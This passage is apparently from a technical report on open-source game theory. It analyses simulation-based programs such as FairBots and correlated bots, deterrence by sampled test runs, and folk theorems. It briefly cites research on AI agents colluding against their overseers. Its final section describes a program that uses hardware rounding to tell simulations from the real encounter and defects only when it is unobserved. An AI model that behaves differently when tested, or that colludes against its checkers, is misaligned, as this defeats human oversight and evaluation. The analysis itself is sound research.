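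This works only if Alice judges the robot by its observed defection rate alone. If she has worked out that Bob will send a robot that defects 11% of the time, she will attribute 20 defections in 100 runs to bad luck and trust it anyway. Bob then has no reason to limit how often his robot defects. Alice does better with a fixed rule that binds her whatever she expects Bob to do.

### Deterring defection takes fewer runs than measuring it

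In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a single run can be enough to deter Bob from defecting. The FairBot copies the one action it simulates, so for each extra dollar Bob gains by defecting, he loses 3(1−ε) dollars on average because the FairBot defects in return. Defection is therefore unprofitable for him if ε is below 2/3.

If ε is 0.05 and Bob defects in one encounter in a thousand, then over a million encounters he gains about $1,000 from defecting and loses about $2,850 when the FairBot defects against him. The FairBot nearly always retaliates in encounters where Bob cooperates, but his average loss is the same as if it retaliated in the ones where he defects. Oesterheld told Filan that it is unclear how severely a player should punish someone who defects 5% more often. Under the FairBot's rule, defecting that much more often would gain Bob 5 cents per encounter and cost him about 14 cents.

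The trust game needs more runs because defection is more tempting. Suppose Alice commits to trusting the robot only if it cooperates in all of *k* independent runs. Let *d*, *c* and *w* be Bob's payoffs from defecting, from cooperating and from being refused. His average payoff is then

*w* + (1−*q*)^*k* · [*c* − *w* + (*d*−*c*)*q*]

For a small *q*, Bob gains about (*d*−*c*)*q* from defecting. His robot fails the test with a probability of about *kq*, which costs him *kq*(*c*−*w*). Defecting therefore gains him nothing if

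*k* ≥ (*d*−*c*) / (*c*−*w*)

This condition is original to this report. It also rules out larger values of *q*, because the slope of Bob's payoff has the same sign as (*d*−*c*) − *k*(*c*−*w*) − (*k*+1)(*d*−*c*)*q*. If that expression isn't positive at *q* = 0, it is negative for every larger *q*.

In the loan game the formula gives (100−20)/(20−0) = 4 runs. The table shows what Bob would do if Alice used fewer, with payoffs in thousands of dollars before the cost of the runs.

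| Clean runs required | Bob's best defection rate | Bob's average payoff | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 | −100 |
| 1 | 37.5% | 31.3 | −15.6 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 23.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 20.6 | 10.3 |
| 4 | 0% | 20 | 20 |

Cooper and colleagues give an example that needs two runs. Player 1 has $3 and can keep it or send it to player 2. If she sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep everything or return $4. Player 2 gets $6 by keeping everything, $2 by returning $4 and nothing if player 1 keeps the money, so the formula gives (6−2)/(2−0) = 2. In their equilibrium, player 1's program simulates player 2's program twice with independent random numbers and sends the money only if it returns $4 both times. Player 2's program always returns $4.

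If player 1 ran only one simulation, player 2 would do best to be greedy a quarter of the time. On average, he would earn $2.25 instead of $2, and player 1 would get $3, the same as if she had kept her money.

Four clean runs rule out only defection rates above about 53% with 95% confidence, so Alice would learn very little from them about a robot of unknown origin. To be 95% confident that trusting such a robot is profitable, she has to rule out rates above 16.7%, which takes 17 clean runs. Ruling out a rate of one in a thousand takes about 3,000. Deterrence takes far fewer runs because Bob chooses the robot's defection rate before the test, and any increase in it loses him at least as much through refusals as it gains him.

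### What deterrence requires

Alice's threat has to be believable. Suppose Bob's robot is built to cooperate and defects only by accident, once in a thousand runs. If it defects in the second of four runs, Alice can guess this was an accident, and refusing the loan would cost her nearly $20,000 on average. If Bob expects her to relent, the test no longer deters him. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* assumes that the simulating player never carries out a threat that would hurt her, and acknowledges that this limits how widely its results apply.

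In a program game, Alice can write the threat into her code, where Bob can read it. But if each run costs money and Bob has already sent a robot that always cooperates, Alice does better to submit a program that skips the runs. So Bob has to see her program before he chooses his robot, or be able to make his robot's cooperation depend on the test. This problem doesn't arise in Cooper and colleagues' example because simulation there is free.

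The threat is easier to believe if some robots always defect. Suppose that 2% do and the rest defect once in a thousand runs. If a robot defects in its first run, there is about a 95% chance that it always defects, so Alice should refuse it for her own sake. But she has to stop the test there, because if the robot cooperated in the next run, she would know that the defection was an accident and would want to trust it.

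The runs must also be independent. If Bob can make the robot take the same action in all four, they deter him no more than one run would, and his best defection rate goes back up to 37.5%. Cooper and colleagues show how this can happen when nested simulations all receive parts of one random sequence. A program can base its decision on a number that every simulated copy receives, so the copies either all defect or all cooperate. A defection with probability *q* can then be detected with probability at most *q*, however many copies there are.

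Alice also needs to know how tempting defection is. If Bob's robot could steal $1 million instead of $100,000, she would need (1,000−20)/20 = 49 runs. With only four runs, Bob would do best with a robot that defects about 18% of the time.

Finally, sampling deters defection only if Bob controls the defection rate and responds to the incentive. A rate of one in a thousand may be an accident of training that he doesn't know about or can't afford to fix. A robot with that rate passes four runs 99.6% of the time, and in a million encounters it would defect about 996 times after passing. Alice would lose little from this in the trust game, but the same rate could be disastrous if a single defection did much more damage.

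The minimum number of runs, four, also gives Bob little reason to prevent accidental defections. If his robot defects by accident 1% of the time, his average payoff falls by only about $20 per encounter, because the money he gains from defecting nearly makes up for the extra refusals. With ten runs it falls by about $1,190, so he has a much better reason to fix the robot.

### How accidents spread through nested simulations

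Accidental defections are a bigger problem when both sides simulate. In a chain of FairBots, each copy repeats the action of the one below it, so one accidental defection can pass up to the real decision.

Suppose each copy has a probability η of defecting by accident, independently of the others, and let *D* be the total probability that a copy defects. It defects if it has an accident, or if it has no accident but copies a simulated defection:

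*D* = η + (1−η)(1−ε)*D*

Solving for *D* gives

*D* = η / (ε + η − εη)

The table shows the result for an accident rate of one in a thousand. The last column shows what a program that always defects earns against a FairBot in the dollar version of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

| ε | Average number of nested simulations, without accidents | Total defection rate | Earnings of a program that always defects |
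|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.33% | $1.90 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 2.0% | $1.15 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 9.1% | $1.03 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 50% | $1.00 |

With ε = 0.01, the accident rate of 0.1% produces a total defection rate of 9.1%. Two such FairBots run separate chains of simulations, so both cooperate in only about 83% of encounters, and each earns $2.82 on average instead of $3. A small ε is therefore risky for programs that sometimes make mistakes.

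The calculation assumes that accidents at different levels are independent. If a confusing prompt makes either all the copies defect or none of them, the total defection rate stays at 0.1%. The designers can also avoid many accidents by using ordinary code to copy the simulated action, instead of having a language model decide again at every level.

### Forgiving some defections

A natural reply is to make the programs more forgiving. Oesterheld shows how to turn strategies for repeated games into programs that keep many of their properties, so a forgiving version of tit for tat can be turned into a program too. In the interview with Filan, he also suggested that a program might cooperate slightly more than its opponent, in the hope of moving both towards a better outcome.

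Suppose a FairBot ignores a simulated defection with probability *f* and cooperates anyway. Bob now loses 3(1−ε)(1−*f*) for each dollar he gains by defecting. With ε = 0.01 and accidents once in a thousand runs, the results are:

| Chance of ignoring a defection | Total defection rate | Bob's loss per dollar gained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.1% | $2.97 |
| 10% | 0.91% | $2.67 |
| 30% | 0.33% | $2.08 |
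| 50% | 0.20% | $1.49 |
| 70% | 0.14% | $0.89 |

Ignoring 30% of simulated defections removes most of the damage from accidents and still deters Bob, but ignoring 70% makes defection profitable. Ignoring defections has exactly the same effect on the program's actions as raising ε. A FairBot that ignores 30% of defections behaves like an ordinary one with ε ≈ 0.31, which would need far fewer simulations. Even a program that always defects earns about $1.92 against either.

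Alice can discriminate better if she runs several simulations and ignores a single defection but not more. Suppose that in the trust game she simulates the robot 100 times and refuses it only if it defects at least twice. A robot with an accident rate of one in a thousand fails this test about 0.5% of the time, compared with 9.5% if she allowed no defections.

Bob can now get away with some deliberate defection, because a single defection no longer leads to refusal. But his best defection rate is only about 0.04%, which is below his robot's existing accident rate, so he has no reason to add deliberate defections. The longer test therefore protects Alice from deliberate defection, and the robot's accidents rarely lead to refusal.

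This solution suits cases where only Alice simulates. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that a lone simulator could run 10,000 simulations, since the other program starts none of its own. If both programs run two simulations at every level and ε is 0.05, the recursion has at most a 5.3% chance of ever finishing, according to a bound from Cooper and colleagues.

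## What does shared randomness add to what simulation can enforce?

If all the programs in a game read the same random numbers, each can simulate every player in reasonable time and arrive at the same simulated history as the others. They can then sustain almost any arrangement that every player prefers to being punished. If each program has only private random numbers, their simulated histories differ, and in some three-player games one player can gain by cheating. The theorems behind these claims assume that a program always gives the same output for the same input, which is often untrue of language models.

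### Why the FairBot fails with three players

As noted earlier, a FairBot that simulates two opponents multiplies its calls faster than a small ε can end them. Let *f* be the chance that the process ever ends. Either the program skips simulation, or it starts two simulations and both of them end, so

*f* = ε + (1−ε)*f*²

The two solutions are 1 and ε/(1−ε). Cooper and colleagues show that for ε below 1/2 the chance can't exceed the smaller solution, which gives the earlier figure of 5.3% for ε = 0.05.

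In some games, each player needs to simulate only one opponent, picked at random. Suppose each of three players can either give everyone $1, themselves included, or keep $2. If one player defects with probability *q*, each of the others will defect with probability *q*(1−ε)/(1+ε), which makes defection unprofitable for ε up to 1/3. Nobody needs to know who defected first, because a defection hurts both of the other players.

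Cooper and colleagues also describe a game in which this matters. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can punish either of them by taking 3 from that player and giving it to the other. Suppose player 1 simulates player 2 and sees a defection. Player 2 may have defected unprovoked, or may be punishing player 3 for defecting in a deeper simulation. Player 1 can't tell which of them to punish without seeing more of the history.

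### A random sequence that sets the depth

The solution from Cooper and colleagues is a program called the correlated ε-grounded π-bot. The π stands for its policy, a rule that turns a history of past actions into a next action. All the players receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1, and each program works as follows:

1. Count how many numbers come before the first one below ε. Call this count *T*.
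2. If *T* is zero, apply the policy to an empty history and act.
3. Otherwise, run every program in the game, including this one, on the sequence with its first *T* numbers removed. Then do the same with *T*−1 removed, and so on down to one.
4. Apply the policy to the resulting history of *T* rounds and act.

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.35, 0.04. The third number is the first below 0.1, so *T* is 2. With two numbers removed, the sequence starts at 0.04 and every simulated program acts immediately, which gives the first round. With one number removed, each simulated program has a *T* of 1, so it computes the first round itself and then acts, which gives the second round. The real programs act in the third.

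All the simulations stop at 0.04, however many players there are. A simulated program also can't detect that someone has removed numbers from the front of its sequence, so it can't determine whether its round is the real one.

Because the policy receives the whole history, it can follow rules that the FairBot can't, such as grim trigger, which cooperates until anyone defects and then punishes forever. In the three-player game above, player 1 can punish whoever defected first.

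The method is very slow if the programs repeat work. With three players, a program at depth *T* causes 4^*T* runs, counting its own, or over a million at depth 10. If ε is 0.01, each extra level is 0.99 times as likely as the one before but takes four times as many runs, so the average number of runs is infinite even though the process always ends. Cooper and colleagues prove that the expected runtime is infinite whenever at least two of the programs have ε below 1/2.

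Nearly all of those runs are duplicates. Each round has only three distinct runs, so a program that stores its results needs 30 simulations at a depth of 10, and an average of 297 for ε = 0.01. With storage, the expected runtime is polynomial in 1/ε, provided the policies themselves run quickly.

### The folk theorem

Cooper and colleagues prove what game theorists call a folk theorem, a result showing that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. It covers any payoffs that meet two conditions:

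- The payoffs are *feasible*, meaning that the players could get them on average by choosing their actions together, with the help of a shared random signal if necessary.
- They are *strictly individually rational*, meaning that each player gets more than their minimax payoff. This is the lowest payoff that the others can hold a player to if the player responds as well as possible.

For any such payoffs, there is an equilibrium of correlated bots that produces them if ε is small enough. In the dollar version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player's minimax payoff is $1, because a player can always keep their own dollar and the other can refuse to give. The theorem covers both $3 each and the lopsided deal in which one player averages $1.80 and the other $3.40. It doesn't determine which of these the players will settle on.

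A shared random sequence helps players cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by letting simulations of several players end together and agree. Without simulation, the sequence does not help, because each player still does better by defecting, whatever the sequence shows.

### Why the programs punish private randomness

Each program in this setting also receives private random numbers. If Bob's program uses them to decide whether to defect, Alice can't reproduce the decision, because her simulation of Bob has to use different numbers.

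The correlated bots therefore treat reading a private number as a kind of move. When a simulated program reads one, they record a special mark in the history instead of the program's action, and the policy can respond by punishing the program. The mark is the same whatever the number was, so all the players still record the same history. The bots check only whether the program read a private number, because no general method can determine whether the number would have affected the output.

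Filan objected that players might not expect punishment for using their own random numbers. Oesterheld agreed that some games could allow private randomness, for example to let a player choose a password. But he also described a thief who picks at random which of 20 things to steal. If the only defence is to be waiting at the thing the thief picks, any private randomness is suspicious.

### Three pirates and a lawyer

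Three pirates have 30 gold coins. Each can cooperate, defect by trying to run off with extra coins, or hire a lawyer.

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10 coins.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two pirates hire lawyers, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 coins each. Everyone else gets nothing, and any remaining coins fall into the sea.
- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9 coins, whatever the third pirate does.
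- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others get 10.

With a shared sequence, the pirates can cooperate until someone defects and hire lawyers from then on. A pirate who defects in the real round gains 4 coins. But she can't tell which round is real, and if the real round comes later, the other two will have seen her defect and she loses a coin. The real round is always (1−ε)/ε times as likely to come later as to be the current one. For ε = 0.01, she is 99 times as likely to lose one coin as to gain four. Cooperation is an equilibrium for ε up to 1/5.

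Now suppose the pirates have only private sequences. Cooper and colleagues call the corresponding program the uncorrelated ε-grounded π-bot. It works the same way, except that each pirate runs the others on shortened copies of their own sequence.

Pirate 1 can exploit this by defecting whenever the number just after the first one below ε is less than 3/4. Shortening a sequence never removes that number, so all the simulated copies make the same choice, as in the trick described earlier. Pirate 2 detects the defection at most three quarters of the time, however many rounds he runs. The same is true of pirate 3, who has a different sequence, and neither result depends on what pirate 1 actually does.

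If the other two respond to a detected defection by hiring lawyers, pirate 1 gets:

| Outcome | Probability | Coins for pirate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Both others hire lawyers | 9/16 | 9 |
| At most one does, and pirate 1 defects | 21/64 | 14 |
| At most one does, and pirate 1 cooperates | 7/64 | 10 |

Her average is 10.75 coins, so she does better by defecting. With a shared sequence and ε = 0.01, the same strategy would earn her only about 9.3 coins, because both opponents would see the defection whenever there was an earlier round to observe.

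The others could respond by defecting instead. Choosing three quarters makes both responses fail, as the table shows for a very small ε. If pirate 1 defects on a share *q* of draws, she averages 10 + 4*q* − *q*² − 4*q*³ coins against lawyers and 14*q* + 10(1−*q*)³ coins against defection.

| Share of draws on which pirate 1 defects | Her average if the others hire lawyers | Her average if the others defect |
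|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.39 | 8.69 |
| 50% | 11.25 | 8.25 |
| 75% | 10.75 | 10.66 |
| 100% | 9.00 | 14.00 |

Defecting is a good punishment for small shares, because pirate 1 usually cooperates and then gets nothing. Hiring lawyers is a good punishment for large shares, because both opponents usually detect her and hire them together. Neither response keeps her below 10 coins for any share between about 69% and 88%, and Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two is no better.

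Oesterheld told Filan that without shared randomness the simulated back-and-forth is "complete fiction". For example, pirate 2 may hire a lawyer because everyone in his simulation has turned on pirate 1, while pirate 3 has just seen three honest pirates cooperate in his own simulation.

### Why more simulation doesn't repair this

Other simulation-based programs, such as the one that runs two independent simulations before it sends money, sometimes do better than the uncorrelated bots. But Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared randomness, none can make all three pirates cooperate for certain in equilibrium. This holds even if each pirate learns exactly how likely the others are to take each action at every lower depth, which is more than they could learn from any number of samples.

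Call the depth of a program the largest number of nested simulations in its run. This varies with the program's random numbers. The proof works as follows:

1. Take the greatest depth *d* that pirate 1 reaches or exceeds at least three quarters of the time, and suppose that she defects whenever she does so.
2. The others can't punish this by defecting, because she would still get 14 coins at least three quarters of the time, which averages at least 10.5.
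3. They must therefore use lawyers, and both have to detect her. Suppose pirate 3 always does and pirate 2 does with probability *x*. If she defects exactly three quarters of the time, she gains 4 × 3/4 × (1−*x*) from escaping punishment and loses *x* from the lawyers. To deter her, *x* must be at least 3/4, and it must be higher if she defects more often.
4. Pirate 2 can see the defection only from a depth of at least *d*+1, so he must reach that depth at least three quarters of the time.
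5. The same argument with pirate 2 as the defector shows that pirate 1 must reach *d*+2 at least three quarters of the time. But *d* was the greatest depth she reached that often.

The result applies to programs that use each other's code only by running it. Programs that compare code could still enforce cooperation among the pirates, but they would be as brittle as they are in the two-player game. Cooper and colleagues leave open exactly which outcomes simulation-based programs can sustain with two players.

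Even in a two-player game, the uncorrelated bots can do more than the FairBot. In a variant of the earlier game, player 1 can send $3 to be doubled, and player 2 then returns either $4 or $2. The players may want to split the gain by having player 2 return $4 half the time. Player 2's bot can return $4 in odd rounds and $2 in even ones, while player 1's bot punishes a $2 return only in odd rounds. Each player then gets about $3. A program that reacts only to the last action can't enforce this, because it can't tell an agreed $2 return from one that breaks the agreement.

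### Games in which payoffs add up

The pirates' problem arises because a lawyer is useless unless a second pirate hires one too. In some other games, each player's payoff is a sum of parts that each depend on only one player's action. Two opponents then don't need to punish on the same occasions, as long as each punishes often enough. For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that needs no shared randomness.

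The game in which player 1 moves money between players 2 and 3 is of this kind. If player 2 defects with probability *q*, his expected gain is 5*q*. He loses 3 if player 1 punishes him and another 3 if player 3 stops cooperating, each with probability at least *q*(1−ε). His expected loss is therefore at least 6*q*(1−ε), so defection is unprofitable for ε up to 1/6.

The dollar version of the Prisoner's Dilemma also has this form, since giving adds $3 to the other player's total and keeping adds $1 to one's own. The trust game with the $100,000 loan does not, because the robot can keep Alice's money only if she has lent it. Shared randomness therefore matters most when punishments have to coincide or when one player's action changes the payoff from another's action.

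### One simulation for everyone

*Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, by Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, avoids conflicting histories by having one device simulate all the players together. A single joint simulation fails because agents who have watched it know they are in the real game, so the paper gives the simulated agents a device too. Each time a device is used, there is a small chance, such as 1%, that the simulation does not start and the agents must act immediately. All the agents see the full record of the simulations below them before they act, and only actions in the real game count towards payoffs.

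Let *p* be the chance that the device runs the next simulation. An agent that is about to act, whatever it has seen so far, is in the real game with probability 1−*p*. In the dollar game, defecting gains $1 if the game is real. If the game is a simulation and the agents use grim trigger, defecting lowers the eventual payoff by $2. Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if (1−*p*) × 1 is at most *p* × 2, so *p* must be at least 1/3.

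Kovarik and colleagues prove that this setting is equivalent to an infinitely repeated game. The real game comes after exactly *k* simulated rounds with probability *p*^*k*(1−*p*), which is also the weight a repeated game with discount factor *p* gives to the round after *k* earlier ones. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. The folk theorem for repeated games therefore applies here too, including its unfair outcomes. For example, one agent could demand to defect unpunished whenever the number of simulations is a multiple of ten. Kovarik and colleagues expect such demands to be limited in practice, because each player has to agree to use the device and would refuse if they expected to be worse off with it.

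The correlated bots do the same job without a central device, since every program can work out the same history from the shared sequence. In 2023, DiGiovanni and Clifton proposed an intermediate design for players who can choose whether to disclose private information. According to Cooper and colleagues, each program runs its own simulations, but a shared device tracks their depth and stops them all at the same level. The programs also return the probabilities of their actions instead of one sampled action. Because this is mixed-strategy simulation, one simulation of each opponent is enough. However, an agent that reasons at length before acting can't easily supply those probabilities.

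Any real sequence or device can support only a limited number of rounds. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the players could put random seeds in their programs and combine them into one, but that seed would also be finite. A program at the maximum depth could detect that its game was real and safely defect. In theory, cooperation in the dollar game then unravels backwards from that round. But with ε = 0.01 and a limit of 2,000 rounds, the programs would reach the limit only about twice in a billion encounters, so defecting only there would gain almost nothing.

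### Later work

The most recent research has focused more on proofs than on simulation. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, lists simulation as a third family of strategies, alongside comparing code and searching for proofs. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) concentrate on proofs because naive mutual simulation can run forever. The ε line and the shared sequence already deal with that problem, but proofs have the advantage that a computer can check them, and Duclaux and colleagues wrote their framework in a language that allows this.

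They also study *partial transparency*, in which a program receives only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. Sampled runs of a neural network would give Alice roughly this kind of information. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency led to more cooperation. They see this partly as a danger, because AI agents that are supposed to check each other might instead cooperate against their overseers.

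### What a neural network would have to provide

To use a correlated bot against Bob's robot, Alice must control the robot's random inputs. In a workable design, ordinary code would read the shared sequence and run the simulations. For each action, it would call the language model with the history in the prompt and a seed taken from the shortened sequence. Alice would also need to see which random numbers Bob's software reads, to check whether any are private.

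The cost seems manageable. At the earlier price of two cents a run, 297 simulations cost about $6. The pirates could use ε = 0.1, which takes 27 simulations on average and costs about 54 cents.

The harder requirement is that the same input always gives the same output. Cooper and colleagues build this into their definition of a program, so we have to infer the effect of breaking it from their proofs. A rounding error that changes an action works like a private random number, because the other players can't reproduce it. The check for private randomness would miss this error because the program never reads a private number. The variation comes from the order in which the chip adds numbers.

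| Result | With accidental variation between identical runs |
|---|---|
| The simulations always end | Still true if ordinary code reads the sequence |
| Stored results keep the expected runtime finite | Still true |
| Folk theorem with a shared sequence | Only approximately true, and only if ε is well above the accident rate |
| Folk theorem for payoffs that add up | Same as above, but the players' histories don't need to match |
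| Joint simulation is equivalent to a repeated game | Still true if accidents are as likely in simulations as in the real game |

Storing results now also prevents a program from getting two different histories when it simulates the same round twice. If the players share the stored results, they all respond to the same history, even when it contains an accident.

The limit on ε comes from the way accidents build up. Suppose three programs use grim trigger and each run has a one in a thousand chance of an accidental defection. The chance that the history contains no accident is

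ε / [1 − (1−ε) × 0.999³]

For ε = 0.01, this is about 77%, so the players would punish each other for no good reason in 23% of encounters. For ε = 0.1, they would do so in only 2.6%, and a pirate would still lose more by defecting than it gained. But some arrangements need a much smaller ε, and accidents could make those unworkable. Shorter punishments would help, and Cooper and colleagues note that their proof doesn't depend on punishing forever.

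Nondeterministic inference affects joint simulation least, because the device runs each simulated round once and shows everyone the same result, so nobody has to reproduce a run. The equivalence between joint simulation and repeated games also covers agents that act at random, so an agent that sometimes errs is equivalent to a player who sometimes errs in a repeated game.

Deliberate use of rounding errors would be much more damaging. Bob could have his program run a calculation whose last digits depend on the hardware, and defect only when those digits match what the real encounter's machine would produce. The program would cooperate in every simulation on Alice's machine, without reading any private random numbers. No theorem about simulation would protect her, because all of them assume that a program can't tell a simulation from the real game. Deterministic kernels would remove this signal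 only if the simulations and the real encounter also ran on the same type of chip with the same software. The simplest way to ensure that is for one host to run both.
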